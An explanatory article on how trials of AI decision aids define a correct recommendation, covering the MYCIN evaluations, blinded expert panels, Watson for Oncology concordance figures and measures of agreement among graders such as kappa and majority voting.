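# Who decides what counts as a correct recommendation in trials of AI decision aids

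## What does it mean for a recommendation to be correct?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or a judgement to a person, who is free to reject it. Researchers have built them for medicine since the early 1970s, when a group at Stanford wrote MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Newer aids propose treatment for gum disease, sort eye patients by urgency or draft plans for air operations.

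A trial of an AI decision aid scores each recommendation against a reference standard, which is whatever the trial treats as the right answer. Machine-learning papers call this ground truth, and medical papers often call it a gold standard. For diagnosis, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) gives the usual definition: the best available method of telling whether a patient has the condition. The best available method can still be wrong, and which method qualifies depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators.

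Trials outside medicine also depend on someone's judgment of what is correct. In January 2026 the US Air Force released results from DASH 3, an experiment in which AI systems and people drew up courses of action, which are military plans for which forces do what, when and by what route. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, published by the Air Force, reports that the best machine-made plans reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", against 48% for plans that people made. Both percentages depend on someone's ruling about which plans were viable.

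### Predictions and recommendations

"This patient has bacterial meningitis" is a prediction, in the sense that a fact will confirm or refute it, perhaps when the lab results arrive in two days. A recommendation such as "Give this patient drug A" relies on predictions, but it also depends on the patient's and doctor's goals, which risks they will accept and which other treatments they could use.

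The physician David Eddy (1990), in *Clinical decision making*, divides a medical decision into two steps: estimating what each option would lead to, which is mostly a question of fact, and then comparing how desirable those outcomes are, which is personal. Decision theorists combine the two steps into one calculation. For each option, they multiply the probability of every outcome by its worth and add the products, then choose the option with the highest total.

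Whether a recommendation is correct depends partly on how much each outcome is worth to the patient. Suppose an operation gives a patient a 90% chance of survival but ends her working life, while a drug gives her an 80% chance and lets her go on working. Count death as 0, survival with work as 1, and survival without work as some number *w* between them. The operation is worth 0.9 × *w* and the drug is worth 0.8, so the operation is the better choice only if *w* is above roughly 0.89. Two doctors who agree on both survival rates can therefore recommend different treatments because they chose different values of *w*, and no blood test or follow-up visit will show which value was right. Marking "operate" as the correct answer in a trial assumes that *w* is above roughly 0.89, even if nobody wrote that assumption down.

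Schwartz and Bergus, in *Medical Decision Making*, describe a 54-year-old woman with probable lung cancer and three options. Chemotherapy with surgery would probably give her five years or more but keep her off work for months. Chemotherapy alone would probably give her three to five years and keep her off work for some weeks. Without treatment, she could go straight back to work but would probably live two years at most. She tells her doctor that she does not want to die young, that mere survival is not enough, and that she would like to keep working. Even if these forecasts were perfectly accurate, they would not settle what she should do.

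### The kinds of standard

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on how the Stanford group tested MYCIN, describe two views of what a trial can use as the right answer. It can be whatever eventually turns out to be true, or what a human expert recommends when given the same information as the program.

Judging a recommendation by what turns out to be true is appealing, and for diagnosis it often works. A surgeon can take a liver biopsy and check a blood test against it. In *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, an editorial on testing medical software, Miller (2002) recommends looking first for a reliable external check of this kind and turning to experts only when none exists. If the diagnosis is not known at first, researchers can follow the patient until the case meets diagnostic criteria set in advance.

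Treatment advice is hard to judge by what later turns out to be true, and Buchanan and Shortliffe gave two reasons. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs that cover the four likeliest bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth, rare one that no expert on the case expected. It is hard to say how the program was wrong. The patient's outcome doesn't settle the question either, since some patients die after the best available treatment and others recover after the wrong antibiotic. The Stanford group therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be mistaken.

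Some trials combine the two. *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage* is the protocol for a study of a ChatGPT-based system for eye disease. Five senior consultants each give a diagnosis and an urgency rating, and at least three must agree. If they don't, the patient returns for further examination, and the researchers exclude anyone who still has no definite diagnosis after three months. Miller's follow-up scheme also excludes unresolved patients. Under both methods, the score covers only the cases that were resolved, which are probably the easier ones.

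A written rule can also supply the answer. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, a test of language models on laboratory cases, started from textbook answers, which two specialists then compared with current guidelines where guidelines applied. In an earlier DASH event, military rules of engagement limited what the software could recommend, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Rules are public and easy to apply consistently, but their authors write them for a typical case. A physician who reviews colleagues' decisions as a departmental quality officer worries in Hektoen International that rigid adherence to guidelines is crowding out the choices of individual patients.

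When a simulator generates the test cases, the "correct" diagnosis is the disease it started from. Miller imagines a program that invents patients from its stored descriptions of diseases. From its entry for lupus, an autoimmune disease, it produces a patient with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. Lupus then counts as correct, but a panel of experts shown the same four findings might settle on Lyme disease. Miller thinks a real expert would accept neither, because the findings are too vague to support any specific diagnosis, and adds that experts rarely say so when consulted as experts.

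The last possible standard is what the affected person wants. Eddy held that the values that count are those of the people who will live with the outcome. MDM Musings (2022) quotes his argument that a patient may let somebody else decide, but that person must understand that the values he or she expresses will fall on the patient. Trials seldom use this standard because graders usually have only a chart and cannot ask the patient.

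### Good decisions and good results

The dispute over eventual truth draws on an older distinction between a good decision and a good result. Davies points out in an introduction to decision analysis for doctors that a good decision may end badly, because chance affects the result. A bad decision can also end well. Peterson's example in *An Introduction to Decision Theory* is Columbus, who sailed west on a false estimate of the size of the earth and came home famous because an unknown continent lay on his route.

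The philosopher Frank Jackson concluded in 1991 that people have to act on what is available to them at the time, and that it makes no sense to hold them to the knowledge of a godlike observer. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, gives the example of Jill, who picks drug A because she knows it is more likely to help than drug B. Drug B turns out to have been the better choice, but on Jackson's account her decision was still justified.

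Heydari Fard does not think reasoning well from the probabilities is enough. A person can do that and still deserve blame, for instance by suspecting a colleague of theft because of crime statistics about the colleague's race. The objection also applies to machine advice, since a system may handle its evidence without error and still recommend something nobody ought to do.

Schwartz and Bergus list the qualities doctors tend to cite in a good decision: it leads to a good outcome, it uses the relevant information and ignores the rest, the person can defend it to others, and it follows from deliberation. They add that it should fit the way the decision maker wants to live. Much of the argument about standards concerns these criteria. Grading recommendations by outcome applies the first, and grading them by guideline applies something close to the third, but neither measures whether the advice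 suited the patient.

Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm tend to find errors in the care. *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives this hindsight bias as one reason why reviewers report too many mistakes. So if a trial is meant to grade decisions, its expert panel should not know how the cases ended.

There is a fair case for judging recommendations by their outcomes. A good decision under uncertainty is one that is *likely* to end well, and over several hundred patients much of the luck should cancel out. Outcomes can also reveal errors that experts share and so would never learn about from one another. But each patient receives only one course of treatment, so the result of the rejected advice stays unknown (the problem of selective labels).

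### One patient and four verdicts

An invented case shows how far the standards can diverge. A 58-year-old violinist arrives at a hospital with a fever, a stiff neck and a severe headache. Her doctors suspect bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain that can kill quickly, but laboratory results will take two days. The decision aid recommends an antibiotic, drug A. The hospital also has drug B, which sometimes damages hearing but kills a rare bacterium that drug A does not. Her doctors give her drug A. Two days later, the laboratory finds that she has a virus, which neither drug treats, and she recovers.

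| Standard | What the graders compare the advice with | Verdict on "give drug A" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Five specialists read her chart as it stood on arrival, and four would give A alone | Correct |
| Guideline | The hospital's protocol requires A and B together for patients over 50 | Incorrect |
| Later finding | A virus caused the illness, so no antibiotic could help | Incorrect |
| Patient's wishes | She would accept a slightly higher risk of dying to protect her hearing | Correct |

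The third verdict is a fair way to judge a prediction but not a recommendation. An aid that had announced "this is bacterial" would have been wrong, but withholding antibiotics for two days from a patient who might have had bacterial meningitis would have been reckless. If the trial team had counted recovery instead of the laboratory finding, the same row would read "correct", and drug A would be credited with a recovery it did not cause. Whoever wrote the guideline could not have known that this patient's work depended on her hearing. A simulator could have produced either verdict, depending on how common its programmers assumed the rare bacterium was.

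### Three jobs for experts

Nearly all of these standards involve experts, but their role varies between trials. Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, distinguished three roles. Experts can do the same task as the system, and the trial team combines their answers into the reference standard. They can judge the system's output directly, without writing an answer key. Or they can be comparison subjects, who do the task so that their scores can be compared with the system's.

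The eye-disease protocol uses its five consultants in the first of these ways. *Periodontitis Risk Assessment and Prevention Planning*, a study of AI advice on gum disease, used three specialists as judges because qualities such as overtreatment are hard to mark true or false. They rated each plan from 1 to 5. To compare the AI with people, the researchers included some plans that people had written, and told the specialists only afterwards.

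Problems arise when one person takes two of the roles. A specialist whose answers make up the whole answer key will score 100% if they are also a comparison subject, and even when five specialists contribute, each one pulls the key towards their own answers. Someone who wrote the key and then judges free-form advice is likely to treat a reasonable alternative as a mistake.

The MYCIN data give an idea of how much a subject's score could rise if he were also a judge. Eight specialists wrote down their own choice of treatment for each case and then rated what ten other prescribers had chosen. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that in 800 ratings, a specialist rejected a treatment identical to his own only 15 times. The prescribers' average approval was 58.5%. If a prescriber with that average took one of the eight seats on the panel and always approved his own choices, his expected score would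 rise to about 64%. On a panel of three, it would be 72%.

*Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes a system that comments on whether a patient's care has followed the guidelines. Two diabetes experts judged 172 of its comments and jointly accepted 156. The researchers, who acknowledged that they had no absolute gold standard, then used those 156 to measure how much the same experts had missed in their own earlier comments. An expert who rejected one of the system's comments therefore could not be counted as having missed it.

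### Who makes the choices

By the time a trial reports a percentage, several parties have shaped it.

- The sponsor chooses the task and the setting. A US Air Force team for battle-management technology led DASH 2, the experiment before DASH 3, alongside three other Air Force bodies that Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* names.
- The developer decides which version of the system goes into the trial. That can matter a great deal: in one case at DASH 2, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.
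- The trial team selects the cases, picks the kind of standard, writes the scoring rules and decides what happens to cases that nobody can settle. In the laboratory-medicine test the team completed the answer key before it formally scored any output, which prevents anyone from adjusting the key to suit the results.
- The panel, where there is one, decides what "acceptable" means in each case.
- The regulator, in fields that have one, decides which standards count as evidence when a developer wants to sell the system.

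Readers often cannot tell how these choices were made. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* reviewed research on how accurately staff sort disaster casualties with START, a widely taught triage method. Two-thirds of the studies gave no details of the reference standard. The rest most often used expert opinion, without stating the experts' credentials.

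## How do panels of experts grade a machine's advice?

Before experts can grade a machine's advice, someone has to choose the cases and the graders, put the answers into a common format, and decide what the graders may know about who wrote each answer. Someone also has to pick a rating scale and a way to combine the ratings into one number. Each choice can raise or lower the system's score even if the system stays the same. The group that built MYCIN learned this over three trials in the 1970s and published enough detail for others to reanalyze the results.

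### Why MYCIN needed a third trial

Shortliffe ran the first trial of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood and approved just under 75% of it. The team was unsure how to interpret this result. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts that the specialists knew they were grading a computer program and seemed to be stricter with it than with a human consultant. They also worked at the university that had built MYCIN, and prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance vary by region.

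For the second trial, the team improved the program, recruited five of the ten graders from other centres and gave the graders patients' charts instead of computer printouts. Approval was again about 75%. The graders still knew the advice came from a computer. One objected that "you'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge", although the graders themselves had only the charts.

The MYCIN team had wanted a majority of experts to approve the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors began to use it. But no human had taken the same test, so a score of 75% could mean that MYCIN fell short of the specialists, or that specialists approve only about 75% of one another's prescriptions. The third trial therefore added human prescribers, and the team hid from the graders which prescriptions were MYCIN's.

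### Choosing the cases and the graders

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes this third trial, which dealt with meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten past patients from a county hospital, all of them hard to diagnose. The set had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

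Hard cases tend to lower everybody's score because experts disagree about them more. Yu and colleagues expected that experts would have agreed more on routine cases, but they chose hard ones because ordinary patients might not have tested either the program or the doctors. Ten cases is a small sample, but each grader had to study ten complicated histories and rate 100 prescriptions, and some graders in the second trial had taken over a year to return their forms.

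Adding graders does not make up for having few cases. In *CDTD-Agent*, a 2026 pilot study of AI advice on diabetes, 30 senior clinicians rated recommendations for a single standardised patient. Their average rating is probably a good estimate of what such clinicians think of the advice for that patient, but it probably doesn't reliably predict how the system would do with other patients.

The eight graders in the meningitis trial all worked outside Stanford and had published clinical reports on managing the disease. Other researchers have been less selective. Kim and Quintana, in *Review of the Performance Metrics for Natural Language Systems*, looked at five evaluations of software that matches patients to clinical trials. The human reviewers ranged from oncologists to trainees on an informatics programme, and only three of the five evaluations reported how far the reviewers agreed. Sixteen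 physicians graded AI answers for *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), and their larger disagreements mostly concerned complicated cases or questions outside the reviewer's own specialty.

### Making the answers look alike

The meningitis trial compared ten prescriptions for each patient. One came from the MYCIN program. Eight came from people who worked from the same written summaries as the program: five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment that doctors at the county hospital had actually given. The researchers put the prescriptions into a standard format and shuffled them. The graders did not know that a computer had written any of them.

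Hiding whether a person or a machine wrote an answer was fairly easy when the answer was a list of drugs. Language models write paragraphs, and their length alone may reveal the source even when the names are hidden. For *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six British diabetes clinicians and a chatbot answered the same questions about invented patients. The researchers suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250 words but set no word limit for the chatbot. The same six clinicians then graded the answers, though never their own.

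Length can also earn marks directly. The physicians in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* did not know who had written the answers, and rated their own colleagues below every version of the AI system on both accuracy and completeness. A complete answer lists the drugs to avoid, the warning signs, the changes in habits and what to do if things go wrong. Software can list all of these at almost no cost, while a doctor may leave out what seems obvious. Some of the AI's lead on completeness may therefore have come from writing more. (AI judges, which are language models that grade in place of people, ranked the systems in a different order.)

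It is less clear how much blinding changes the scores. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians put 25 real clinical problems to three language models and rated the answers, knowing where they came from. The same physicians later rated answers to 25 other problems without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. The models' median score was 4 out of 5 both times.

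This is weak evidence that doctors no longer mark machines down simply for being machines. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about a quarter to half a point. The physicians also typed the questions themselves the first time but received finished answers the second time, so blinding was not the only thing that changed. They rated their satisfaction, which did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. Opposite prejudices can also cancel out in an average, if one grader distrusts computers and another is impressed by them.

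### From ratings to a score

The graders in the meningitis trial rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The researchers counted the first two ratings as "acceptable". If they had counted only equivalent prescriptions, the scores would have been lower, and prescribers with unusual but defensible habits would have lost the most.

Newer trials more often have experts rate each of several qualities from 1 to 5, and the experts may agree well on one quality and hardly at all on another. Among the 30 clinicians in the *CDTD-Agent* pilot, agreement between individual graders ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate. Averaging all eight into one grade mixes a fairly reliable measurement with some that are close to noise.

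There are several ways to combine the graders' scores.

- The team can count every rating separately, or count the cases in which most graders approved. Yu and colleagues did both.
- It can take the median, so that one very harsh or very generous grader has little effect. The drawback is that if one of three graders thinks a plan is dangerous and the other two like it, the median shows only that the plan was liked.
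- It can have the graders talk. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* (2026), five raters discussed any answer on which their scores differed by more than one point. Two of them were surgical residents and the other three were senior specialists, so it is easy to guess who might have given way.
- It can use a statistical model that allows for strict graders and difficult cases. The researchers behind *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) did this with five oncologists' ratings of 237 plans, a third of which oncologists had written.

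### What the meningitis panel decided

The graders accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
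| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

This answered the question the first two trials had left open. Stanford's own specialists could not get near 90% either, so MYCIN's 75% was a better result than it had seemed. The student's 30% shows that the panel could tell a beginner from a specialist.

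But MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the ten included a student who scored 30%, so that result alone doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The ranking also depends on how the ratings are counted. The county hospital's doctors were well behind MYCIN on individual ratings but tied with it when only the panel's majority verdicts were counted.

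The last column uses a different reference standard, the organism the laboratory eventually found, and the prescribers rank differently on it. Faculty 5 had the second-lowest approval from the panel but never missed a treatable cause, while Faculty 1 had the second-highest and missed one. The three cases in which MYCIN failed to win a majority show how the two standards can give different results. In each case the program prescribed penicillin alone, which would have worked against the organism found. In two of them, most graders wanted a pair of drugs until the organism was known. In the third, four graders also chose penicillin and four rejected it, so there was no majority.

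Checking whether the treatment covered the organism is not obviously a better standard than the graders' judgment, because a doctor who gives every patient several powerful drugs will rarely miss anything. The county hospital's doctors did something similar, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, when one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. Extra drugs expose the patient to side effects and further infections. The graders could consider these risks, which a count of missed organisms leaves out.

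### How far the graders agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, went back over the 800 ratings and checked how often each pair of graders agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that pairs of these leading specialists agreed 59.1% of the time on average.

Letsinger also classed each of the 100 prescriptions as generally acceptable if at least six of the eight graders accepted it, and generally unacceptable if at most two did. The other 53 fell in between, so the panel had no clear opinion on them.

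Some of the ratings contradicted each other. Besides the 15 times a grader rejected a treatment identical to his own, a grader gave different marks to identical treatments from different prescribers 22 times. The total was 37 of 800, or 4.6%. Graders were told to judge only the choice of drug, but the forms also showed the doses, and some graders probably marked prescriptions down for the dose.

The specialists had different opinions about how to treat these patients. Letsinger tested whether the disagreement came from one odd case or a few unusually strict graders, either of which the team could have corrected for, or from rival schools of thought. He found that it was spread fairly evenly over the cases and prescribers, that strictness explained almost none of it, and that there were only slight signs of rival schools.

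The eight graders also judged one another's choices of treatment. They scored 69.9% on average, compared with 55.5% for the Stanford faculty, and half of them beat MYCIN. They may have been better doctors, but three of the five Stanford specialists would have qualified for the panel. Another possible explanation is that some graders saw the ten prescriptions before choosing a treatment. They were supposed to write down their own choice on the first page of the form before turning over to see the prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking ahead. Anyone who did would have had ten suggestions to choose from, which the Stanford doctors did not have.

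### A blinded panel in 2026

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Before an urgent-care appointment, each of 98 patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as usual. The researchers took the clinician's list of possible diagnoses and treatment plan from the medical record and compared them with AMIE's. Three internists from a panel of eight graded each case, and the researchers used the median of the three grades.

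The researchers who tested AMIE had to do more than Yu and colleagues to make the answers look alike. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so they cut the two lists for each patient to the same length. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite both plans under the same headings, and checked 270 of the rewritten texts by hand for changes in meaning. When asked to guess which answers were AMIE's, the graders were right 59% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 69%, so the disguise worked fairly well.

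Cutting the lists could lower AMIE's score, however. AMIE's full list, of up to seven diagnoses, contained the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients, while its first three contained it for 75%. Wherever a clinician had listed only three possibilities, AMIE lost credit for anything it had ranked lower. That may be fair, since a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but it is a decision about what deserves credit. The rewriting may have helped AMIE a little, because a Gemini 2.5 model reworded both plans and AMIE itself ran on Gemini 2.5 models.

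The graders found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality and cost.

The AMIE trial had nearly ten times as many patients as the 1979 trial, used real appointments instead of written summaries, and checked whether the blinding had worked. The older trial was stricter in other respects. Its graders came from outside the university and did not know that a machine was involved. All eight AMIE graders knew this and are among the paper's authors, and most worked at the same medical centre as the clinicians they graded.

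The 1979 prescribers also had identical information and worked separately. The Boston clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, and they received AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment. Most of those who answered a survey had read this material. Their diagnoses may have been as good as AMIE's partly because they had seen AMIE's. The comparison of treatment plans is less affected by this problem, since the clinicians never saw AMIE's plans.

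I would add one thing from 1979 to the Boston design: a medical student.

If a trial includes no prescriber who should score badly, a finding of "no significant difference" can mean either that the two sides were equally good or that the panel could not tell good advice from bad. The gaps in practicality and cost show that these graders could detect some differences, but not that they could have detected a difference in safety.

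### Concordance and Watson for Oncology

Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of a named group of experts. Measuring it takes less work than collecting a panel's ratings, because the experts have usually made their decisions already. IBM relied heavily on concordance to promote Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Physicians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped develop the system using their own guidelines, selected literature and, as The Hospitalist reported, more than 1,000 training cases. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

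The best-known test took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. A tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cancer cases together, had chosen treatments for 638 breast cancers there between 2014 and 2016. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) ran the same cases through Watson in 2016 and reported 93% concordance between Watson and the board. Four of the paper's eleven authors were current or retired IBM staff, and another was Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN.

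Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, reviewed the paper and found two much lower figures for the same patients. The board's original choice was Watson's "recommended" treatment in 46% of cases. Including cases where it was on the "for consideration" list raised the figure to 73%. Coiera objects to the longer list because the paper did not say how many treatments were on it, and the more options a system lists, the more likely one is to match.

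The rise from 73% to 93% came from a second review. Treatments had changed since 2014, and it would have been unfair to mark Watson wrong for recommending one that the board could not have known about. The board therefore reviewed the cases on which it and Watson had disagreed again, without seeing Watson's answers. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* gives the later figure as 90%, as first presented in 2016, and interprets the increase as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science.

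But the board did not look again at the cases in which it had agreed with Watson. As Coiera points out, the second concordance figure could therefore stay the same or rise, but not fall. At 73%, about 466 cases matched and 172 did not. To reach 93%, roughly 128 of the 172 must have become matches. If the board had also reviewed the 466 and changed its mind about a tenth of them, concordance would have been about 86%.

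Some of the 128 changes may not have been due to new science. MYCIN's graders sometimes gave the same prescription two different marks, and a tumour board that reconsiders a difficult case two years later will sometimes choose differently for no particular reason. If Watson listed several treatments, the new choice had a fair chance of being among them. The trial team could have measured this inconsistency by having the board reconsider a random sample of all 638 cases.

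The choice of cases and the handling of the data also affected the result. The researchers left out four rarer types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. Two senior trainees read the records and entered the details by hand, and Coiera notes that nobody checked whether they would have entered the same case in the same way. Watson's recommendations may therefore partly reflect the trainees' judgement.

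### What agreement with one hospital shows

In the Indian trial, concordance before the second review was 79% for cancers that had not spread and 46% for those that had. Somashekhar told The Hospitalist that some of the variation in concordance between types of tumour came from the number of treatments available. Where there are few, two advisers will often choose the same one. A high concordance rate may therefore reflect the lack of options as much as the quality of the advice.

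Concordance varied even more between hospitals. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) report in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* that oncologists in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. At a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, concordance was 73% for colon cancer and 43% for stomach cancer, according to pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*.

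These trials covered different cancers and probably different versions of the software, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the explanations for them are similar. IBM blamed the Korean result on differences between local treatment guidelines and those at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where Watson was trained. The Danish doctors said that Watson relied on American guidelines and on American studies that they would have discarded. In each case, concordance measured how closely one hospital's practices matched those of a hospital in New York, not which hospital treated its patients better.

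In its account of the Indian results, IBM presents the 90% agreement as evidence of Watson's value. For cancers that had spread, where agreement was lower, IBM says that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden sound recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. That may well be true, but if agreement counts in the system's favour and disagreement does not count against it, no result could have counted against Watson.

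Somashekhar and colleagues suggested that Watson might be most useful in centres with few cancer specialists, but concordance is weak support for this. An aid that always agreed with a hospital's doctors would change none of their decisions, except perhaps by making them faster. An aid can improve care only where it disagrees with the doctors and is right, and those cases count as failures when concordance is the measure. To find them, somebody has to grade the disagreements, ideally an outside panel that does not know which treatment the machine recommended.

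In the 2026 trial on gastrointestinal tumours, five raters scored how closely language models' advice matched a tumour board's decisions. When the advice diverged, two surgeons checked whether the model had understood the case and whether its advice followed German guidelines. This gives a model some credit for a defensible disagreement. The surgeons did not check advice that matched the board's, so an error shared by the model and the board would have gone unnoticed, much as it would have in Bengaluru.

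Concordance figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with one another. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of research in MYCIN's field, puts the average agreement between language models and specialists on antibiotic decisions at about 50%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4, and some of their advice was potentially harmful. Still, 50% looks better next to the 59.1% agreement among MYCIN's graders, who only had to agree on whether a prescription was acceptable.

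## What does disagreement among experts do to the score?

Suppose five doctors vote on whether a recommendation is acceptable, and the trial team treats the majority's verdict as correct. A system that disagrees with a 5 to 0 vote has probably made a mistake, but if the vote is 3 to 2, a system can agree with two of the five doctors and still lose the point. The more split votes a trial contains, the lower the score even an excellent system is likely to get. This limit is called the agreement ceiling, and to estimate it the trial team has to know how often its experts disagree.

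### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. But graders can agree by luck. If two graders each accept 80% of recommendations at random, both will accept 64% of them and both will reject 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

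A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In each of two invented examples, a pair of graders judges the same 100 recommendations, and each grader accepts 10 that the other rejects.

| | Both accept | They differ | Both reject | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders who accept 80% of the advice | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
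| Graders who accept 50% of the advice | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

For the more generous graders, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. They agree as often as the stricter graders, but much more of their agreement could be luck. MYCIN's graders accepted about 54% of the prescriptions and agreed 59.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.18.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the advice is good. Even careful graders will then accept almost all of it, and a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. A trial report is easier to interpret if it gives the percentage agreement, kappa and the share of advice that the graders accepted.

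### What a majority vote adds

If each grader is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a three-person panel will be right 89.6% of the time (all three in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%). With five graders, the majority will be right 94.2% of the time.

The gain disappears if the graders all make the same mistakes. If they learned the same wrong rule, and it misleads them on the same 20% of cases, the majority will be right 80% of the time however many graders vote. Partly shared mistakes remove part of the gain. Suppose a tenth of the charts leave out a crucial test result, so that every grader gets those cases wrong, and each grader is right on about 89% of the rest. Each is still right about 80% of the time overall, but a panel of three reaches 86.9%, a panel of five reaches 89.0%, and no panel can exceed 90%.

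A majority vote can make the standard less accurate than a single expert's judgment. If a case is so deceptive that each expert has only a 40% chance of getting it right, the majority of three has a 35% chance.

Real graders' mistakes are sometimes close to independent. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three ophthalmologists check photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Each found about 75% of the moderate or worse cases. If their misses had been independent, a majority vote would have found about 85%, and it actually found 83.8%. But the answer key came from three other eye specialists, so the comparison could not detect mistakes that all six shared. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* also found that pooling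 separate readings helped, in this case with X-rays of the lower back.

### How many experts a standard needs

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the cases rather than between the raters. In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999) measured it for 24 physicians who judged from written chest X-ray reports which conditions the patients had. A single physician's ratings had an average reliability of 0.80. Reliability was highest for conditions such as a collapsed lung (up to 0.97) and lowest for pneumonia and fluid around the lungs (down to 0.67).

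Hripcsak and colleagues concluded that one or two raters would give a reliability of 0.70, which they thought was enough for measuring a system's overall performance. Judging the system case by case would take a reliability of 0.95, which would require about six raters. Some random errors in the answer key matter little to an overall score because they are spread over many cases. But to tell a developer that the system was wrong about a particular patient, a trial team needs a key that is right about that patient.

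Reading a report for a stated condition is a fairly easy task. Hripcsak and colleagues mention an earlier study of a more complex one, in which a single rater's reliability was 0.19. A standard formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.19, a panel of five reaches a reliability of 0.54. Reaching 0.70 would take 10 raters, and reaching 0.95 would take 81. Judging treatment advice is probably closer to the complex task than to reading reports. Many trials with three or five graders can therefore support at most an overall score.

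### The coin-toss model

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. They assume that if three of five panel members call an X-ray abnormal, another radiologist with similar training has a 60% chance of doing the same. Since the majority's answer counts as correct, the new radiologist's expected accuracy on such X-rays is also 60%. More generally, an expert's expected accuracy equals the probability of agreeing with the majority.

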